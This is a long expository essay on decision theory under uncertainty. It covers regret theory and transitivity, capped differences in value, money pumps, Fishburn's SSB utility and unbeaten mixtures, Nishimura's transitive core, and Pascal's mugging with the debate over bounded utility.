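The first step is to show that two gambles are equally good if they give the same chances of the same outcomes. For the rotated gambles, all three comparisons produce the same regret lottery, so V has the same value each time. If V is at least zero, then X is at least as good as Y, Y as Z, and Z as X, so transitivity makes all three equally good. If V is below zero, none is at least as good as the next, so by completeness each is worse than the next. Transitivity rules out this cycle, so the three gambles must be equally good.

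Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, extend this to all gambles in three stages:

1. If all states are equally likely, one gamble is a rearrangement of the other. Repeating the rearrangement eventually leads back to the first gamble, and each repetition produces the same regret lottery, so all the gambles along the way tie.
2. If the probabilities are fractions, we can split the states into equally likely parts. For example, probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become three, two and one parts of size 1/6.
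3. If some probabilities are irrational, we divide the states into tiny equal parts and give both gambles the same outcome on whatever does not fit. The altered gambles tie by the second stage. As the parts shrink, the alterations affect less and less of the probability, so continuity makes the original gambles tie as well.

Expected utility now follows quickly. Since ψ(x, x) is always 0, whatever two gambles share has no effect on which is better. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, but for some W, an even chance of Y or W beats an even chance of X or W. By the first step, we can arrange the gambles so that they give the same outcomes of W in the same states. Replacing W with anything else then leaves every score unchanged. Replacing it with Y shows that Y beats an even chance of X or Y. Replacing it with X shows that an even chance of X or Y beats X. By transitivity, Y beats X, which contradicts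 our assumption.

This proves the independence axiom for even chances. That axiom, together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, is enough to give a utility function by the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument.

Axioms for regret theory lead to the same conclusion. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory for pairs of acts from axioms similar to Savage's but without transitivity, though he has to strengthen some of the others. Diecidue and Somasundaram (2017), in *Regret theory*, use different axioms and find that the theory departs from expected utility only by relaxing transitivity, so adding transitivity back gives expected utility.

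### A better gamble that loses

The first step of the proof also reveals a fault in the capped rule that appears with only two gambles. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024) show that, under the theorem's conditions, the dominating gamble must be better. To prove this, we rearrange the outcomes of the two gambles so that the dominating one is never worse in any state and is sometimes better. The rearranged dominating gamble is then better than the other, and because rearranging doesn't change how good either gamble is, the original dominating gamble is better too.

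The capped rule can prefer the dominated gamble. Take X from the first section, and improve each of Y's outcomes by 4:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Improved Y | 14 | 4 | 24 |

X is 6 better in each of the first two states and 24 worse in the third. Capping each difference at 10 gives 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, so X wins. But X gives an equal chance of 20, 10 and 0, while the improved Y gives an equal chance of 24, 14 and 4.

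A person who feels regret has some defense here. As Bell argued, they can say that getting 14 when they could have had 20 is a worse outcome than getting 14 with nothing to regret, so listing the amounts of money leaves out something they care about. This defense is much less useful to someone who caps differences in the number of lives saved. The people saved in state 1 are no worse off because another option would have saved more people, so the 14 lives are worth the same whatever the alternative was. To prefer X, this person has to hold that it matters which state each outcome occurs in, even though the states matter to people only through their outcomes.

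### The counterexamples of 2024

In the 2011 paper, the first step of the proof was Proposition 1, the claim that transitivity and continuity are enough to make gambles with the same chances of each outcome equally good. Chang and Liu's *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (2024) showed that this claim is false as stated, using two examples in which ψ(x, y) = x − y.

In the first example, V is −1 for every regret lottery, so no gamble is at least as good as any other, or even as itself. These preferences are transitive because nothing satisfies the "if" part of the condition, and they are continuous for a similar reason. But no two gambles are equally good, even when they have the same chances.

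In the second, slightly less strange example, V is minus the average absolute difference between the two gambles' outcomes, so it is zero when they give the same outcome in every state and negative otherwise. Each gamble is now as good as itself, but not comparable with any other. For X and Y from the first section, the absolute differences are 10, 10 and 20, so V is −40/3 in either order, and neither gamble is at least as good as the other.

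Both examples lack completeness, and they show where the argument about rotated gambles needs it. If V is below zero, X is not at least as good as Y, but we need completeness to conclude that X is worse.

The theorem assumed completeness, so the examples do not contradict it. In the *Errata* published by the journal, Bikhchandani and Segal accept that Proposition 1 fails without completeness and restate it with all the theorem's assumptions, which they say had been implicit. They also admit that they had not defined continuity.

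The definition in the errata makes the proposition trivial. Under this definition, if every gamble in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and their probability distributions approach that of X, then X is at least as good as Y. A similar condition applies to gambles that are no better than Y. If X and Y have the same distribution, we can use a sequence in which every gamble is Y. Since Y is both at least as good as itself and no better than itself, the two conditions imply that X and Y are equally good. This form of continuity therefore assumes that the states do not matter, which the proposition was supposed to prove.

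The three-stage proof from September 2024 solves this problem. It uses a weaker form of continuity that applies only when the outcomes themselves become close in all but a shrinking share of the states. A series that repeats Y does not approach X in this sense, so the proposition no longer follows immediately. Bikhchandani and Segal then show that the weaker form implies the stronger one under the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem therefore holds with a weaker continuity assumption than the version in the errata uses.

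Someone who wants to limit differences could still give up completeness. Under the least controversial rule of this kind, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good in every state. We can write this as a regret rule by letting V be minus the average size of the negative scores. The rule is transitive and continuous, and it always ranks a gamble higher if it is better in some states and worse in none. So Proposition 1 would still require completeness even if we added this last condition. But the rule does not rank most gambles worth thinking about, including X, Y and Z, because each is better than the others in some states and worse in others.

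### Gambles that do not share states

The theorem depends on pairing outcomes that occur in the same state. With two unrelated gambles, there may be no natural pairs. In *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (2014), Bikhchandani and Segal give the example of someone who bets on black at roulette instead of playing craps. When the ball lands on red, the bettor is unlikely to compare the loss with each roll of dice they never saw, and more likely to regret not playing craps.

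In this version, the person compares each outcome of X with the whole of Y. If preferences are transitive, we can replace Y with its certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount exactly as good as Y. Comparing outcomes with whole gambles does not guarantee transitivity, but it no longer limits transitive preferences to expected utility. Two families of preferences are possible:

- **Betweenness preferences:** A random choice between two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. If the person averages the scores, these are the only transitive preferences possible.
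- **Consistent preferences:** Changing all outcomes of both gambles in a certain systematic way never changes which is better. For example, adding the same amount to every outcome, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, may leave the ranking as it was.

This allows a limit on differences. Let a gamble's certainty equivalent c be the amount for which the average of f(v(x) − c) is zero, and rank gambles by c. We cap the difference between each outcome and the value of its own gamble, rather than between the outcomes of two gambles in the same state. The ranking is transitive because each gamble's c depends only on that gamble.

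With a cap of 10, the gambles X, Y and Z from the first section all have a certainty equivalent of 10. The gambles that formed a cycle in the previous section, (20, 0, 0), (10, 4, 4) and (0, 8, 8), have certainty equivalents of 5, 6 and about 5.3. The first is 5 because the gain of 20 − 5 = 15 is capped at 10, which exactly offsets two losses of 5. Adding 990 units of distant value to every outcome adds 990 to each certainty equivalent, so the order stays the same. This rule is therefore transitive and also ignores a fixed amount of value that nobody can affect. Neither bounding totals nor averaging capped differences between gambles achieves both.

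But it treats large stakes oddly. Suppose a gamble saves a million lives with some probability or else none, and the cap is 10 lives. A 49% chance of success is worth about 9.6 lives for certain, while a 51% chance is worth about 999,990. At 49%, the possible gain counts as only 10 and is slightly less likely than the loss, so a sure amount just below 10 balances them. At 51%, the gain is more likely, so the sure amount must be within 10 of a million to balance them. Replacing the cap with the arctangent of the number of lives changes the two values to about 16 and 999,984.

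Raising the chance from 10% to 12%, by comparison, increases the gamble's worth from about 1.1 lives to 1.4. Independence rules out treating equal increases in probability this unevenly, since under expected utility two percentage points add the same expected utility whatever the starting probability. The 2011 theorem doesn't apply to the rule because the rule does not compare gambles state by state, so outcomes that two gambles share can affect which is better. For very large stakes, the rule's verdict depends mostly on whether success is more likely than failure.

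### Close and distant gambles

People's preferences might cycle in some situations and not in others. Bikhchandani and Segal's 2021 paper considers this possibility because experiments on regret usually involve less than $50, while decisions about insurance or investments can involve thousands. Getting $8 rather than $0 may count for more than getting $8 rather than $4 and $4 rather than $0 combined. Bikhchandani and Segal find this less convincing for $8,000, $4,000 and $0, where even the smaller differences are too large to ignore. People may also think harder about large decisions and notice their mistakes.

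However, a rule that averages ψ and is not expected utility has cycles in both kinds of decision. Bikhchandani and Segal prove that these cycles occur among gambles as close as we like to any given gamble, and also among gambles as far apart as we like. They measure the distance between two gambles by squaring the difference in each state, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

For the first part, we can build a cycle from gambles that differ only with small probability. Suppose three gambles all give 50 with probability 99%, and otherwise give the outcomes of X, Y and Z from the first section. The shared 50 adds nothing to any comparison, so each gamble still beats the next under the cap, by a hundredth of the original amount. The distance between them falls from about 14 to 1.4, and replacing the remaining 1% with a smaller probability would bring them closer still. For gambles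 that are far apart, we can replace 20, 10 and 0 with 2,000, 1,000 and 0. Under a cap of 10, each still beats the next by 10/3.

Using Vs that do not average, Bikhchandani and Segal construct one rule with cycles among close gambles but not distant ones, and another with cycles among distant gambles but not close ones. They also study preferences that follow a regret rule around each gamble, where the rule may differ from one gamble to another. These local rules can all use the same ψ, and their Vs must give the same sign to any regret lottery they share. As a result, cycles among close gambles occur either around every gamble or around none.

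For someone who caps differences, the size of the stakes has the opposite effect to the one Bikhchandani and Segal expect for ordinary regret. Differences within the cap count in full, so cycles can occur only when some differences exceed the cap, and those are the cases the cap is meant to handle.

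## Since 1982: choosing among three or more options when preferences cycle

A person who caps differences can always choose between two gambles, but with three they may have no best choice. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) describes such a person as frozen, because they find a better option whichever one they consider. The difficulty is smaller for someone who compares two gambles by drawing one random result from each, since their comparisons of three gambles form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time. But it always arises for a fixed rule that produces cycles, as a cap does. Defenders of cyclic preferences have proposed two solutions, drawing lots or scoring each option against the whole menu.

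The three gambles from the earlier example form a cycle when the three states are equally likely and differences are capped at 10. X gives 20, 0 and 0 in the three states, Y gives 10, 4 and 4, and Z gives 0, 8 and 8. When the capped differences are added up, X beats Y by 2, Y beats Z by 2, and Z beats X by 6.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the one from the first section, in which a person pays a trader for each swap around the cycle. Suppose the person holds X and loses 0.5 units of value in every state with each trade.

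1. The trader offers Z for X. The fee reduces Z's two gains from 8 to 7.5, and its loss still counts as 10, so Z wins by 5 and the person accepts.
2. The trader offers Y for Z. The fee takes 0.5 off Y's advantage in each state, so Y wins by 0.5 and the person accepts.
3. The trader offers X for Y. X also wins by 0.5, so the person accepts.

The person now has X again but is 1.5 poorer in every state. The difference rule gives them no reason to stop, because the fees they have already paid lower both options equally and cancel out in the subtraction. After 14 rounds, they have paid 21 in every state, which is more than the largest prize. Someone who judged their wealth as a whole might stop after a few rounds.

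According to Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Fishburn replied in 1991 that this argument applies "transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. His point is that money has a single scale, which someone with cyclic preferences may not accept as a measure of everything else. But the argument relies very little on that scale, because X without the fees is better in every state than X with them, and the difference rule itself ranks it higher.

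### Foreseeing the trades

A better reply is that the person can see what the trader is doing. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended their theory to menus of more than two options. They showed that someone who follows the extended theory does not keep trading around a cycle forever, and that no trader can bankrupt them this way.

Foresight can help even without a new theory. Suppose the trader plans to make the same three offers but will leave for good after a refusal. The person can work backwards from the last offer. If they hold Y at that point, they will swap it for X, so accepting Y at the second offer would leave them with X after paying three fees. Refusing Y would leave them with Z after paying one, which they prefer. They will therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, paying a single fee for a gamble they prefer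 to their original one.

This no longer works if the trader comes back after a refusal. Suppose the trader will make exactly three offers whatever the person does, each time offering the gamble the person prefers to the one they hold. The person knows they will accept the last offer. If they still hold X at the second offer, they will end up with Z and pay one fee if they refuse, or end up with Y and pay two if they accept. They prefer Y to Z even after the extra fee, so they would accept, and they would also accept if they held Y or Z. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to Y with two fees, and accepting it leads to X with three. They prefer X to Y even after the extra fee, so they make all three trades. They end up with X again but 1.5 poorer, although they predicted every step and could have kept X for nothing by refusing three times.

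They could avoid this by choosing a plan for all three offers and keeping to it. *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* (LaValle and Fishburn, 1988) compares this holistic way of choosing with naive and sophisticated procedures that take one stage at a time. In the example, a naive person compares only the gamble they hold with the one on offer, and makes all three trades. A sophisticated person works backwards and also makes all three. A holistic person sees that three trades lead to a worse version of X, and rules that plan out.

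The three procedures can give radically different results when preferences cycle, but they agree when preferences are transitive. LaValle and Fishburn accept this as an argument for transitivity. It does not specifically support expected utility, because the procedures also agree in a more general transitive theory. LaValle and Fishburn still think normative theory should allow cycles, because intelligent people can have good reasons for them in many situations.

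### Reasons to keep a cycle

Fishburn believes that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. One of his examples comes from a 1954 study by Kenneth May, who asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners:

- one who is very intelligent, plain and well off
- one who is intelligent, very good-looking and poor
- one who is fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich

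Suppose someone compares three options on intelligence, looks and wealth. The first option beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. If they prefer whichever option in a pair is better on more traits, their preferences will form a cycle, and it is not obvious which of the three preferences they should give up.

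Paul Anand, another critic of transitivity, wrote in 2009 that economists and philosophers had dramatically reevaluated its status. One defense of cycles is that an option's value can depend on the alternative. Choosing X over Y is then a different act from choosing X over Z, so a person can like one and dislike the other without contradiction.

This is plausible when the alternative changes how the person will feel, as it does in regret theory. But if an option counts as a new one whenever its alternative changes, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. Someone who uses this defense therefore has to explain which differences between alternatives matter. As with regret, this is hard for someone who caps differences in lives saved.

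### A number for each pair of gambles

Fishburn developed a theory of utility that does not require transitivity. Germain Kreweras had described the basic idea in 1961, and Fishburn gave axioms for it in 1982. The theory assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of gambles, and p is better than q when the number is positive. It is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility, after two conditions:

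- **Skew-symmetric:** φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so p's advantage over q is as large as q's disadvantage against p.
- **Bilinear:** If p is a random choice between two gambles, its score against q is the average of their scores against q, weighted by their probabilities. The same applies to q.

The scores for pairs of outcomes that are certain therefore determine all the other scores. If p gives outcome a with probability p(a), and q gives outcome b with probability q(b), then φ(p, q) is the sum of p(a)·q(b)·φ(a, b) over all pairs of outcomes. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus the expected utility of q.

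Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences have this form exactly when they are continuous, convex and symmetric. Convexity implies, for example, that if two gambles are both better than q, so is a random choice between them. Symmetry is more technical, and Fishburn was unsure whether to regard it as a testable claim or a convention. If we add transitivity, we get a theory in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility. To get expected utility, we also need independence.

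The formula pairs every outcome of p with every outcome of q, as if separate draws decided the two gambles. With separate draws and the same cap, Y beats both X and Z by an average of 0.67, and Z beats X by 0.22, so X, Y and Z no longer form a cycle. But a cycle remains in an earlier example, where the options were a certain 10, a 49% chance of 30 and a 51% chance of 20 (0 otherwise). Separate draws only reduce the 49% gamble's advantage over the 51% gamble from 4.7 to 2.3.

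*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) compares gambles that share states by applying φ within each state and then averaging over the states. The difference rule fits this version, with φ(x, y) = f(v(x) − v(y)) for certain outcomes. X, Y and Z therefore still form a cycle. Averaging only divides their summed scores of 2, 2 and 6 by three, so we can keep using the sums.

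### A mixture that no option beats

Now suppose the person can draw lots, choosing X with probability a, Y with probability b and Z with probability c. By bilinearity, this mixture has the following scores:

- against X: 6c − 2b
- against Y: 2a − 2c
- against Z: 2b − 6a

No option beats the mixture if none of these scores is negative. The first requires b to be at most 3c, the second c to be at most a, and the third b to be at least 3a. All three conditions hold only if a = c and b = 3a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the mixture is 0.2 of X, 0.6 of Y and 0.2 of Z. All its scores are zero, so it ties with each option.

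In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the score between the other two. Oddly, this means that a bigger win for Z over X makes Z less likely. If Z beat X by 16 instead of 6, the probabilities of X, Y and Z would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. X has to become less likely, or Z would beat the mixture. Since X beats Y, making X less likely helps Y, so Z has to become less likely too, or Y would beat the mixture.

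Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that every finite menu has an unbeaten mixture. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option from the menu. If the first player names i and the second names j, the second pays the first φ(i, j). A negative payment means that the first player pays the second. The theorem guarantees that, for some amount V, the first player can draw lots in a way that wins at least V on average whatever the second player does, and the second player can draw lots in a way that limits the first player's average winnings to V.

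Because φ is skew-symmetric, the two players are in the same position. If the first player uses the second player's lottery, the first player can guarantee at least −V on average. The most the first player can guarantee is V, so V is not negative. If the second player uses the first player's lottery, the first player gets at most −V on average. The first player can guarantee V, so V is not positive and must be zero. The first player's lottery therefore scores at least zero against every option and, by bilinearity, no other mixture beats it.

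If one option beats all the others, the lottery gives that option probability 1. For larger problems, *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows how to write the whole decision as a table and then find the best choices by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

There may be several unbeaten mixtures. In an example from Fishburn, four acts have these payments in four equally likely states:

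| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

With a cap of $2,000, each of the four acts beats the next, and the fourth beats the first. Choosing among all four with equal probability is unbeaten, but so is a coin toss between the first and the third.

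### Drawing lots or simply picking

The mixture only ties with Y, but we draw lots rather than take Y because X beats Y and does not beat the mixture. If preferences were transitive, X would beat anything that ties with Y, including the mixture.

The difficulty is that after the draw, the person would always rather have another option: X if the result is Y, Z if it is X, and Y if it is Z. Brandl and Brandt answer the money pump by pointing out that it offers the options in separate pairs. Someone who could choose any mixture of the three would choose the unbeaten one, and no offer made before the draw would tempt them to exchange it. After the draw, the trader can start again, so the person still has to stick to a plan.

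The draw doesn't raise expected value either. The mixture has an expected value of 6, the same as Y, while X's is about 6.67. Anyone who has to justify a decision to the people it affects may find it hard to explain why they left it to chance for no average gain.

Sometimes we can divide a resource instead of drawing lots. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who have to divide a national budget among education, transportation, health and the military. The delegates have four proposals, A to D, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The unbeaten mixture is 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C. The delegates can adopt this mixture as the actual budget, with 25% for education, about 27% for transportation, 30% for health and about 18% for the military.

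This solution does not carry over to a cap on differences. Suppose X, Y and Z are projects, and dividing the money among them divides their results in the same proportions. Spending 20% on X, 60% on Y and 20% on Z produces 10 in state 1 and 4 in each of the other states. These are the same outcomes as Y's, so X beats the divided plan by 2. Drawing lots avoids this defeat because the rule caps the difference for each possible result of the draw and then averages, whereas dividing the money averages the results before the cap is applied.

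### Scoring each option against the whole menu

Regret theory originally covered only choices between two options. Its extension to larger menus lets a person pick one option without randomizing, but their preference between two options can then depend on what else they could choose. Sugden builds this dependence into his axioms for every pair of acts.

Quiggin's *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets* (1994) shows that requiring non-manipulability is enough to determine the form of regret theory for larger menus. A person would be easy to manipulate if adding an option that is worse in every state could change their choice. Comparing each outcome only with the best outcome available in the same state prevents this, because an option that is always worse never provides the best outcome.

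With X, Y and Z all available, the best outcomes are 20, 8 and 8. If we cap each shortfall at 10 and add them up, a smaller total is better:

| Menu | X's shortfall | Y's shortfall | Z's shortfall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 8 | 10 | – | X |
| Y and Z | – | 8 | 10 | Y |
| X and Z | 16 | – | 10 | Z |
| X, Y and Z | 16 | 18 | 10 | Z |

The rule agrees with the difference rule about every pair and also gives a single choice from the full menu. But someone who would choose Y from Y and Z chooses Z when X is added. Adding X raises the best outcome in state 1 from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to Y's shortfall there but nothing to Z's, which was already at the cap.

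So someone who controls the menu can still make Z win by adding X, which Quiggin's requirement allows because X is not worse than the others in every state. Unbeaten mixtures are more stable when the menu changes. In the budget example, removing proposal D changes nothing because D has no share in the mixture. More generally, Brandl and Brandt show that an outcome chosen from a larger set remains a correct choice from any smaller set that contains it, provided that both sets include all mixtures of their members.

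A longer menu can also make regret worse. In *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, Hepburn and Irons (2007) study three models of people searching for a good option. They find that beyond a certain number of options, adding more makes people who feel regret worse off.

### The transitive core

Another possibility is to keep only the preferences that fit together. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, considers how to infer someone's true preferences when mistakes have made their choices intransitive. His transitive core counts x as at least as good as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

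- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

The resulting ranking is always transitive, but it may leave some options unranked. Nishimura proves that no other method satisfies his six axioms when there are more than three options. The axioms require, for example, that the method add no preferences the person lacks and keep any preference that is not part of a cycle.

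The core can recover the exact order of a person's utilities even if the person fails to notice small differences. Suppose someone is indifferent between two options unless the options' utilities differ by more than some threshold. The core recovers the order if the utilities are spread over more than twice the threshold, with no gaps between them. When x is slightly better than y, some third option reveals the difference because it is either noticeably better than y but not than x, or noticeably worse than x but not than y.

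The core is much less informative when strict preferences form a cycle. If X, Y and Z are the only options, it keeps none of the three preferences. Even one unusual preference can have a large effect. In one of Nishimura's examples, a person prefers higher numbers to lower ones, except that they prefer the lowest to the highest. The core ranks all the numbers in between but doesn't compare the lowest or the highest with anything.

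If we apply the core to all possible gambles, it keeps the judgment that a gamble is better if it is better in some states and worse in none. Nishimura proves this for regret theory, and the same argument works for a cap. He leaves open exactly which other comparisons survive in regret theory. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, propose a related method for finding the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and is coherent with the rest.

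The transitive core cannot repair the capped rule's violation of stochastic dominance. In the earlier example, the rule prefers outcomes of 20, 10 and 0 in the three states to outcomes of 14, 4 and 24, although the second gamble stochastically dominates the first. The core drops this preference because the two gambles form a cycle with a third, whose outcomes are 0, 20 and 10. But the core never adds a preference that the person lacks, so it leaves the two gambles unranked instead of ranking the second above the first.

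## 2007 to 2022: Pascal's mugging and the proposal to bound differences

Regret is one reason to compare options state by state. Another comes from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous stakes that the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posted online in October 2007. A ceiling on utility solves the puzzle but makes choices depend on things nobody can affect, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A reader of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, hoped to avoid both problems by limiting the difference in value between two options instead of the value of each.

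### A mugger without a weapon

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers, in which 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

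The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the probability that it is true may not be low enough to justify ignoring it. One way of making Occam's razor precise gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. An extra arrow adds only a few bits to the program, so it divides the probability by a modest factor but multiplies the number of victims by more than anyone could write down. The expected number of victims therefore rises with each arrow, and someone who goes by expected value has to pay.

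Readers objected that refusing might just as easily save the people as kill them. Others answered that people keep their word slightly more often than they do the opposite, and with so many lives at stake, even a tiny imbalance is enough to make paying the better choice in expectation. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation for refusing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 in a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in exchange for a promise of happy days. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, and he counts two happy days as twice as good as one. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days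 would be worth as much to him as the money. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

An upper bound on utility limits how much the mugger's offer can be worth to Pascal. Suppose Pascal expects 10,000 more happy days and his utility from v happy days is v/(v + 10,000), which puts him at 1/2. Giving up one day lowers his utility by 0.000025. Even endless happy days would add only about 1/2, so he should give up the day only if the chance that the mugger delivers is greater than one in 20,000. More generally, if he expects v happy days and his utility is v/(v + K), the chance has to exceed 1/(v + K), however much the mugger promises.

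This minimum chance depends on how much Pascal already has. If he expects a million happy days, his utility is close to its upper bound, and one day is worth so little to him that he would give it up for any chance above one in 1,010,000 of an unlimited prize. A threat works at even smaller chances. He would give up a day to avoid any chance above about one in 101 million of losing all his million days, because that loss would take him down nearly the whole utility scale.

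Some people think that refusing the mugger shows that a person's utility is bounded. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, utility is unbounded only if, however small the chance of winning, some prize would make the gamble worth paying for. One participant in a LessWrong discussion would not pay 100 dollars for a one in a googolplex chance at any prize (a googolplex is a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and concluded that their utility function was bounded. Another replied that people have no built-in utility function and have to choose one that fits their principles. If one of those principles is to treat similar people alike, the natural first choice is to count every life equally, which makes utility unbounded.

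### Two buttons

A ceiling on utility might seem to make people careless about large numbers. In another LessWrong exchange, someone imagined two buttons, one that cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer and one that cures 1,000,000 and pays whoever presses it a dollar. The question is whether a person near the ceiling would take the dollar, since one more life would add almost nothing to their utility.

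They might if the ceiling applied to lives alone. If saving n lives scores n/(n + 1,000), the last life adds about a billionth, and a dollar scored separately could easily add more. But the participant who had suggested the ceiling wanted to add everything up before applying it. If a life is worth 10 million units and a dollar is worth 1, the first button gives 10,000,010,000,000 units and the second gives 10,000,000,000,001. Any increasing function of these totals, bounded or not, ranks the first button higher.

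Bounding totals therefore keeps the order of sure outcomes and changes only how bets are ranked, though that change can be large. If saving n people has a utility of n/(n + 1,000), saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of 0.5, slightly more than an even chance of saving 1,000,001.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In September 2020, Beckstead and Thomas first published their proof that every theory is reckless, timid or intransitive. The proof shows that no formula can avoid verdicts like this one without having another serious flaw.

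If a theory is not timid, then for some size of cut, say 0.1%, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for cutting the probability. We can start with a sure prize and cut its probability by 0.1% again and again, each time raising the prize enough to make the new gamble better than the last. After about 27,600 cuts, the chance of winning is below one in a trillion. If the theory is transitive, this last gamble is better than the sure prize. The same steps work for any sure prize and any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

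To show a drawback of timidity, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. An engineer could change it to save 10,000 lives with probability 0.099 and 999 lives with probability 0.001. This looks like a clear improvement, since at worst it saves one life fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by 10 and takes one more life off the smaller number. After 1,000 changes, the smaller number is zero, and the mechanism saves a vast number of lives with probability 0.099. A timid theory cannot rank this above the original, so if it is also transitive, it cannot count every change as an improvement.

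With the utility n/(n + 1,000), the seventh change already makes things worse, though it has a 9.9% chance of adding nine billion lives and only a 0.1% chance of losing one life. If differences are instead capped at 1,000 lives, every change is an improvement and the last mechanism ranks above the first, so in this case the cap gives the natural answer to every comparison without a cycle.

### Ancient Egypt

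The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson connects ceilings on utility with an old objection to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average happiness. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. The decision also depends on the Egyptians' happiness for someone who puts a ceiling on the value of total happiness, because it affects how much room is left below the ceiling.

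Beckstead and Thomas's objection about distant galaxies applies to every timid theory, even one without a ceiling. In their example, three options lead to different numbers of good lives:

| Option | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Here N is a trillion times n, and q is less than a trillionth of p. For some numbers like these, a timid theory must imply that C is no better than B, because C has a slightly lower chance of producing any lives. But the n lives in the first column could be in another galaxy, where we cannot affect them. In that case, C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with more than a trillion times the probability, and the theory still does not rank C higher. If we cap differences instead, the distant lives cancel out and C is clearly better than B.

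Being unsure about the past can have even stranger effects. In another of their examples, people live in a utopia with a long and happy recorded history, but historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation invented it. Let utility be u = v/(v + 10), where v is the total value in the world. Suppose v is 9,990 if the history is true and zero if it is false, and the chance that it is false is one in 1,000. One policy adds 100 units of value if the history is true, and another adds one unit if it is false. The second policy raises expected utility about nine times as much as the first, although the first adds almost 100,000 times as much expected value.

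A 2012 LessWrong post describes a mugger who exploits the same weakness. He tells someone who remembers an immensely long and happy life that the memories are false, and offers to extend their real life for five dollars. Losing five dollars hardly matters if the memories are true, because the person's utility is already so close to its upper bound, but the offer is worth a great deal if they are false.

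Defenders of bounded utility reply that the past rarely affects ordinary choices. If a happy past makes everything we can still achieve worth a tenth as much, it reduces the value of everything we might give up by the same factor. This is nearly right when the stakes are small compared with v + K, since v/(v + K) is almost a straight line over the range that matters. They also point out that the bound can be large. If the whole of ancient Egypt counts as 1 and the bound is 10¹⁰⁰, we don't need to study Egypt to decide what to do.

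But a person with such a high bound would again accept the mugger's offer. Bostrom's mugger asks for one happy day in return for a one in 10 quadrillion chance of a vast reward. A person with utility v/(v + K) refuses only if v + K is less than 10 quadrillion days, or about 3,400 years of life for each of eight billion people. If v includes everyone's happy days, past and present, then any bound low enough to make the person refuse is also low enough for human history to affect their choices.

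### Utilities that ignore a fixed background

Some utility functions do ignore a fixed amount of background value. We can find all of them by asking what happens when we add the same amount c to every outcome. If this never changes the ranking of any gambles, the shifted function u(v + c) must represent the same preferences as u(v). By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it can then differ only in its zero and its unit:

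u(v + c) = a·u(v) + b

The numbers a and b can depend on c but not on v, so for every v, the slope of u at v + c is a times its slope at v. If u is smooth, its slope must either be constant, which makes u a straight line, or grow or shrink by a fixed percentage with each step, which makes u an exponential function.

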